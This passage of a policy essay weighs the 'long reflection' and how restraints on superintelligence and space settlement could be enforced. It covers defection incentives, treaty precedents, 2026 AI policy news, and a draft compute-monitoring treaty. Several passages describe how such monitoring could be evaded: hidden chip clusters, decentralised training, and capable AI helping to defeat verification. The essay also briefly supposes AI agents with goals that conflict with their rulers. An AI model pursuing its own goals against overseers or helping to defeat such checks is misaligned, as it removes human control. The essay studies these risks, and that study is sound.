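A pluralist can accept that lock-in is likely and still reject step 4 on behalf of some groups. For example, members of a religious movement might believe they must carry life to other stars in their own lifetimes. Under a long reflection, they would be allowed to preach this but not to do it. A philosopher who thinks people discover what is valuable through long debate loses nothing by waiting, because she wants to debate. The restraint applies equally to both, but it stops only the believers from living by their convictions.

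Schliesser's criticism of MacAskill supports this. He finds that MacAskill pays little attention to conscience, and thinks this makes him obtuse about politics. A person acting on conscience doesn't regard her view as a hypothesis for others to test. The fallback of pushing for "morally exploratory" values also treats moral views as hypotheses, since it would build openness to revision into the future while claiming to protect every attitude to morality. *The technology of liberalism* warns that AI may by default favour utilitarian over liberal aims, but denies that people can or should "solve moral philosophy". Liberals of this kind want rules that let people live together without an answer, so devoting a period of history to finding one already takes sides.

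Defenders can reply that leaving everyone free to act isn't neutral either. If the movement launches a self-sufficient fleet and claims a thousand star systems, it takes an option away from everyone who wanted to settle them differently or leave them alone. Liberals ordinarily let conscience govern a person's own life but not the use of things that others have an equal claim to. Schmidt's concern with the freedom of future people provides the same reason, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how people discover value.

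This reply works well for galaxies but badly for some other things defenders have proposed delaying. Ord's 2020 list included the freedom to take on new biological forms. Someone who alters her own body on religious grounds takes nothing from anyone, unless such changes give a few people lasting power over the rest. The protective argument holds up better for people who never wanted to debate when the list is short and its items would foreclose other people's choices. Even then, believers who feel called to go have to trust that permission will come, and if it takes a thousand years, they will have died without going.

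### Whether liberal institutions already do the protecting

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think that markets and democracy can govern even a civilisation spread across the stars. They deny step 1 for societies that are already liberal, and deny that step 3 calls for anything new. They point out that the argument for lock-in depends on a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, which no institution in history has had. Elections, separated powers and individual rights all exist to prevent it. They see no obvious path from general AI to such an institution in a democracy, and ask why groups that disagree would give up power permanently when contracts and laws already let them make binding agreements that last for a moderate time.

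They also argue that democracy corrects mistakes without needing wise voters, because people need only notice that things are going badly and remove the government. They think this matters more when the future is hard to predict and bad rulers could last longer. They also give a reason to expect moral progress. People who fear unwelcome moral truths can avoid them by cutting themselves off, but a sect that retreats to the desert may die out, while one that preaches to outsiders risks being persuaded by them. If open discussion tends towards the truth, those who take part in it will gain influence.

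History gives the critics some support. Reason's reviewer notes that the gains in health, wealth and morals that MacAskill celebrates came only after the spread of free speech, secure property, tolerance and the rule of law. Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Marx, who correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth but did not foresee that democracies would respond with the welfare state.

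But rulers in Marx's time needed human soldiers, officials and workers, and so had to make concessions to them. AI might remove that need. Goldstein and Salib answer that AI agents may have goals of their own and come into conflict with their rulers, and that cheap new weapons may make citizens more dangerous to governments. The first answer assumes that developers fail to make AI obedient. If the second is right, governments would have strong reasons to watch everybody. Elections aren't a complete safeguard either. MacAskill includes India, Hungary and Turkey among the countries where leaders have recently entrenched or extended their power.

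Goldstein and Salib argue that the long reflection faces a dilemma. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. If people have to stop change on that scale in order to think about it, the reflection is illiberal. If they don't, liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, and it is unclear what defenders want to add. Handing the thinking to a superintelligence has the same problem. Either society must obey the superintelligence's conclusions, or the superintelligence can only argue for them in public and may persuade few people.

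Ord largely accepts the second half of the dilemma, since he regards the reflection as a continuation of existing moral debate. He adds a short list of steps that must wait while growth continues. But an economy 360 times larger would make those steps harder to delay, because many more groups could afford a starship.

Goldstein and Salib also need fixed rules. If every AI system could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create their own voters. They suggest capping the total AI vote, limiting how fast AI systems may reproduce, or putting some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking, as the American Bill of Rights does. People would adopt these restraints now to stop one group from taking permanent control, so Goldstein and Salib in practice accept the lock-in paradox.

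The critics depart from the minimal version most clearly over space. They favour dividing it into clear, medium-sized holdings, even first come, first served, and letting trade move resources to those who value them most. They note that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel began with enormous advantages and no longer dominate their markets. But the American government could break up Standard Oil because it was far stronger than the company. If MacAskill is right that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, no later government could do the same to their owners. Democracies would have to agree on limits to the size of holdings before the first ships left, and hold back anyone who wanted to leave sooner.

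## How much enforcement the lighter versions still need

Stopping a space fleet that wants to leave takes some power, and defenders and critics of the long reflection disagree most about how much. Stocker thinks that power would have to be authoritarian. Ord wants to delay only a few steps, such as superintelligence and galactic settlement, and thinks critics exaggerate what that would take.

### Stocker's argument from defection

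Stocker starts with the people who would live through the wait, many of whom would have to give up near-term gains, perhaps from new technologies. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be like the carved figures that hold up a building, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Stocker doubts that 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests for people more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Longer lives might help, since most people could then expect to see the reflection end, but he points out that extending lives that much is one of the choices people were supposed to postpone.

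Stocker expects some people to start settling the galaxy before the reflection is finished. A group that values being first more than the benefits of a finished reflection has a selfish reason to break it. He compares the Allies in the Second World War, for whom it may have been rational to build nuclear weapons, despite the danger to humanity, to keep the Axis powers from getting them first. The temptation also grows as others become more likely to break the reflection, because everyone then gains less by waiting.

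Suppose a finished reflection is worth 100 to a group and reaching the galaxy first is worth 40, while a group that waits and is overtaken gets nothing. The group should wait only if it thinks the reflection has more than a 40% chance of surviving. If ten other groups could break it and each is 97% likely to hold out, the chance is 74%, so the group waits. With forty such groups the chance falls to 30%, and the group goes early even though every other group is very reliable. Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer to find, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some genuine goods can't be combined in one society. If that is right, a finished reflection is worth less than its supporters hope, and fewer groups will wait.

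Stocker concludes that humanity would need "authoritarian political institutions" able to stop individuals and groups from acting in their own rational self-interest. But creating such institutions is one of the decisions the reflection was meant to examine first. *Blog Chapter 4 Summary and Bibliography* (2022), a follow-up to *Reading List Preview*, warns that a global hegemon that held back technology against people's wishes might itself cause suffering on an enormous scale.

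Stocker goes too far when he says that everyone would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero. In the example, groups do wait when there are few others or when they would gain little by going first, and enforcement can reduce that gain. If the other groups could stop an early launch seven times out of ten, going first would be worth 12 instead of 40, and even the group with forty rivals would wait. So imperfect enforcement may be enough against people who weigh their chances, but it isn't enough against believers who would go first whatever the odds, or for a technology that could kill everyone the first time somebody succeeds.

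Stocker's best argument against his own position is that the reflection might be very short. By one estimate he cites, all the thinking humans have done amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, and a planet-sized computer could do 10⁴² every second. If moral philosophy were only a matter of computation, such a machine might finish before anyone had time to defect. He replies that people would first have to build the machine, and could make the same irreversible mistakes while building it.

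How many people defect also depends on what the restraint denies them. In the forum debate on Hanson's criticism, the participant who thought it unrealistic to fund Alzheimer's research while forbidding lives beyond 120 argued that people can't delay a technology when there are strong near-term or selfish reasons to develop it. A cure for ageing would be an extreme case, because nearly everyone would want it for themselves and their parents. A single country that allowed the treatment could attract patients from all the others, and a government that enforced a ban on it would be leaving its own voters to die of old age. The participant conceded that a delay might work for technologies that are very expensive to develop and offer no clear selfish benefit.

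Galactic settlement fits that description well, since the people who pay for a starship will probably never learn what happened to it. Superintelligence fits only half of the description, because it is very expensive but whoever builds it first might expect enormous wealth and power.

### Whether existential security already covers the short list

Ord's comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggest a reply, though he doesn't spell it out. Any secure civilisation would have to prevent the steps he would delay, just as it would have to prevent engineered plagues. On this view, the long reflection needs no enforcement beyond what survival already requires.

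For superintelligence, the reply is strong as long as the main danger is losing control of it. The reply weakens once engineers know how to build one that obeys. Survival then no longer requires a ban, and the remaining reason to wait is that the owners might use the machine to impose bad values permanently. Ord counts that as an existential catastrophe too, so his list still matches his definition of security. But the enforcers would now be restraining people whose machine works and who can offer cures for diseases, and would probably lose much of their public support.

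The reply is weakest for galactic settlement. Independent settlements would help humanity survive many disasters, as Ord himself has noted, so keeping people at home is a restraint that security doesn't require. It would at least need little enforcement until growth allows many groups to obtain starships.

Stocker would not accept the reply even for superintelligence, because he thinks existential security can't be reached without the kind of power he fears. He thinks that eliminating the risk of nuclear war, for example, would take a radically different political order, perhaps a global government or a hegemon with a monopoly on nuclear power. If he is right, the reply only moves the coercion to an earlier phase of history. Hanson, who also worries about world government, thinks preventing nuclear war takes much less. The last eighty years support Hanson to some extent, since rival states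 have avoided nuclear war without a common ruler. But living with the risk falls short of existential security, and nobody knows whether rivals could keep the risk low enough for thousands of years.

### What each version would still forbid

The other versions of the long reflection also need rules, and the consequences of breaking them vary a great deal.

| Version | What people must still forbid | Who would enforce it | What one defector could do |
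|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal version | Superintelligence, self-sufficient settlements around other stars, and anything people later add to the list | The states that lead in AI and spaceflight, through inspections and licences | Build a superintelligence that kills everyone or lets its owner settle the future |
| Informal process | Whatever would end open debate for good, such as a dictatorship nobody could overthrow; Ord would also keep the minimal version's list | Nobody over the debate itself; courts, voters and rival states against would-be dictators | Silence debate at home, or everywhere if strong enough |
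| Morally exploratory world | Conquest, closed exits, brainwashing and perhaps very large populations | A coalition of societies against conquest, and some kind of court for the other rules | Conquer the rest; smaller breaches would mainly harm the defector's own residents |
| Separate shares with trade | Seizing other people's shares, extortion and perhaps extreme cruelty | A common court with force behind it, or AI systems that enforce contracts | Extort the other owners, or ruin its own star systems |
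| Viatopia | Whatever makes catastrophe likely or closes off the best futures | MacAskill leaves this open; his examples are a leading country and a worldwide convention | As much as under the minimal version, if nobody has yet made superintelligence safe |

The minimal version bans only a short list of steps, so enforcers have fewer people to stop. But those steps are the most dangerous ones, and the minimal version might not survive a single breach, so enforcement has to be strict. The morally exploratory world has rules on schools, borders and perhaps family size, so there are more ways to break them. Most breaches would be local, though, and other societies could respond with sanctions or by taking in refugees. A coalition could tolerate dozens of such breaches in a century.

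The lighter versions aren't full alternatives either. A morally exploratory world or a system of separate shares would end if one society built a superintelligence and used it to conquer the others. Both therefore need the ban on uncontrolled superintelligence, or some other way to stop its first owner from dominating everyone. The informal process also needs a safeguard against concentrated power. The follow-up to *Reading List Preview* favours an ongoing, bottom-up reflection, which would avoid some of Stocker's objections because no one imposes it. The follow-up adds that "all" people have to do is "keep states and corporations from being too powerful", and puts "all" in quotation marks to acknowledge that this demands a lot.

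If space were divided into separate shares, courts could not reach the owners of easily defended star systems to rescue their victims, so rules against cruelty would have to take effect before the owners left.

### The record of narrow restraints

Governments and scientists have agreed to several limited restraints on dangerous or irreversible steps, without a world government. Four of them resemble what Ord proposes.

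| Restraint | Term and way out | Monitoring | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959): no military bases, weapons tests or nuclear explosions | No end date; a member can leave only after an agreed amendment stalls | The main members may inspect any station or ship at any time | No known weapons test or military base; critics suspect that Russian seismic surveys are a search for oil, while Russia calls them science |
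| Outer Space Treaty (1967): no nuclear weapons in orbit and no national claims to territory in space | No end date; one year's notice | Visits to bases on the Moon and other bodies; no inspection of satellites | None proven; in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972): no development or stockpiling of biological weapons | No end date; three months' notice | No inspectors; members can complain to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme until the early 1990s |
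| Norm against heritable gene editing | No worldwide treaty; national laws and scientists' declarations | Ethics committees, journals and trial registers | A Chinese scientist produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 |

The Antarctic Treaty was easy to keep because its members gave up little that they wanted. The continent had no permanent population, and mining there was unprofitable. Seven countries claimed territory, and the treaty neither recognised nor rejected their claims. While it is in force, nothing a country does can strengthen or weaken a claim. A similar clause might suit distant star systems, since people could leave ownership undecided without agreeing on what to do with them. Galactic settlement would be as visible as an Antarctic base but harder to reverse, because governments can bring Antarctic staff home by ending their supplies.

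The treaty's clean record is also short, since it has been in force for only 65 years. If restraints of this kind failed once a century on average, there would still be about an even chance of seeing no failure in that time. The record is therefore very little evidence about whether such a restraint could last for thousands of years.

The Outer Space Treaty bears directly on Ord's second example, although it doesn't forbid settlement. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a state that wanted to delay a starship could refuse a licence. States accepted the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit fairly easily because these offered little advantage over missiles on the ground. From 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that would travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit. The United States did not treat this as a violation, because the missile would not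 complete an orbit and the Soviet tests carried no warhead. The rule against claiming territory may come under more strain as space becomes profitable. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own what they mine from asteroids, without claiming the asteroids.

**Biological weapons.** This is the closest and most discouraging parallel to superintelligence. The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian work. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after the senior scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected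 in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its managers, later said he had believed that the Americans were running a secret programme too. This is close to what Stocker predicts, because suspecting a rival of cheating became a reason to cheat.

A secret superintelligence project would be easier to find than a secret bioweapons programme. A laboratory that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, whereas the most advanced AI currently needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But the world survived twenty years of Soviet cheating on the bioweapons ban because nobody used the weapons in a war. A superintelligence project hidden for that long might succeed well before a defector exposed it.

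In 2015, scientists at an international summit said it would be irresponsible to produce gene-edited children until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

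The norm mostly survived, partly because few parents need the technique. Couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually choose among their embryos instead. The breach also came to light quickly, because the scientist wanted credit for it. A company or government that expects to gain power from superintelligence has more reason to keep its work secret. Restraint on superintelligence is easier to enforce in one respect, because it doesn't yet have to stop small teams, whereas one scientist with a few colleagues broke the norm on embryos.

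These cases fit the forum participant's view that restraints last when people have little selfish reason to break them. They also show that governments can end a restraint lawfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the aims and exit terms of such agreements, cites as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The United States left it in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. If a restraint ended once every 500 years on average, whether by cheating or withdrawal, it would have about one chance in 400 of lasting 3,000 years. Ord's ideal delay would therefore need rules that people could restore after a failure, which may be possible for starships but not for superintelligence.

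### Restraint on superintelligence in late 2026

Restraint on advanced AI became a serious political question in 2026, though hardly anyone in power has proposed the kind of delay Ord wants. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

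In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress should slow enough for safety to keep up. A second essay, published on 30 November, proposes compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, and government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes AI can be built safely, expects great benefits from it, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Stocker illustrates the last reason with the Allies and the atomic bomb.

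Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A lasting limit would be closer to Ord's proposal than a six-week delay, but Altman and Brockman were arguing about how capable superintelligence should become, while Ord would prefer that nobody build it yet.

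Some politicians want to go further than the minimal version, which lets people adopt a technology once they have made its risk low. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a new federal department to police the industry.

The American government opposes binding limits. In September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of the main AI companies that relies on internal and external auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Democrats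 will control Congress from 2027 and may try to pass safety laws, possibly with some Republican support.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American aims include preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

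Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and doesn't limit what companies may build. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC that the competition for AI supremacy would continue and that the United States was tightening its limits on the chips China can use.

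Those chip limits might eventually help a treaty, although their purpose is to keep China behind. Amodei supports a bill that would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, and any agreement to delay superintelligence would also have to start by locating the chips.

### What a treaty would have to check

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could develop it safely. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere,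 might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The draft measures a training run by the total number of calculations it takes. The coalition would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could still use existing AI.

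To check compliance, the coalition would first locate existing chips through company reports, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and then track every new one from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those buildings to make sure people were only running existing models. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do part of the inspectors' work.

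A rough calculation shows why the draft sets the limit at so few chips. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, sixteen of them would take a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. But a hundred hidden sets of sixteen, costing about $50 million, could reach 10²⁴ in a week if they could work together efficiently over ordinary networks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that governments might also prohibit research into decentralised training, because such research would endanger the verification system.

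The research restrictions are the part most likely to worry a liberal. Scher and colleagues would forbid work that advances towards superintelligence, and would check compliance through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers, among other methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 kinds of mechanism for such checks, but leaves open exactly which research to forbid. Somebody would have to decide that, and the ban would affect some scientists who had never used a large computer.

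Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and the coalition could disrupt their projects if necessary. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. This is less than the world government Stocker has in mind, since each of the two would check the other independently, but it would still give them a great deal of power over everybody else. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course creates more. They also say the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet.

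Keeping such an agreement going may be harder than starting it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Chips keep improving and multiplying during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the level at which everyone else stopped. If a hidden project would take 24 months today and the computing power it can hide doubles every year, a project started two years into the pause would take six months, and one started after three years would take three. If inspectors need six months to discover a project and respond, they can deter cheating for only about two years. In Gan's model, the pause holds until about month 25 if both countries do matching safety research and can verify it, and until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A limit on chip production would slow the decline in the time a secret project needs, but these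 pauses are far shorter than Ord's thousands of years.

AI could also help people cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that can withstand highly capable AI, which is a reason to start a delay early.

Better training methods would also weaken the limits, because people could train equally capable systems with less computation. If improvements halved the computation needed each year, a limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to one after four years, and inspectors would soon need to monitor ordinary computers. The ban on research exists partly to prevent this. Monitoring can stay confined to large data centres and a few thousand specialists only if the ban works almost perfectly. Otherwise, enforcers will have to choose between watching far more people and letting the delay end.
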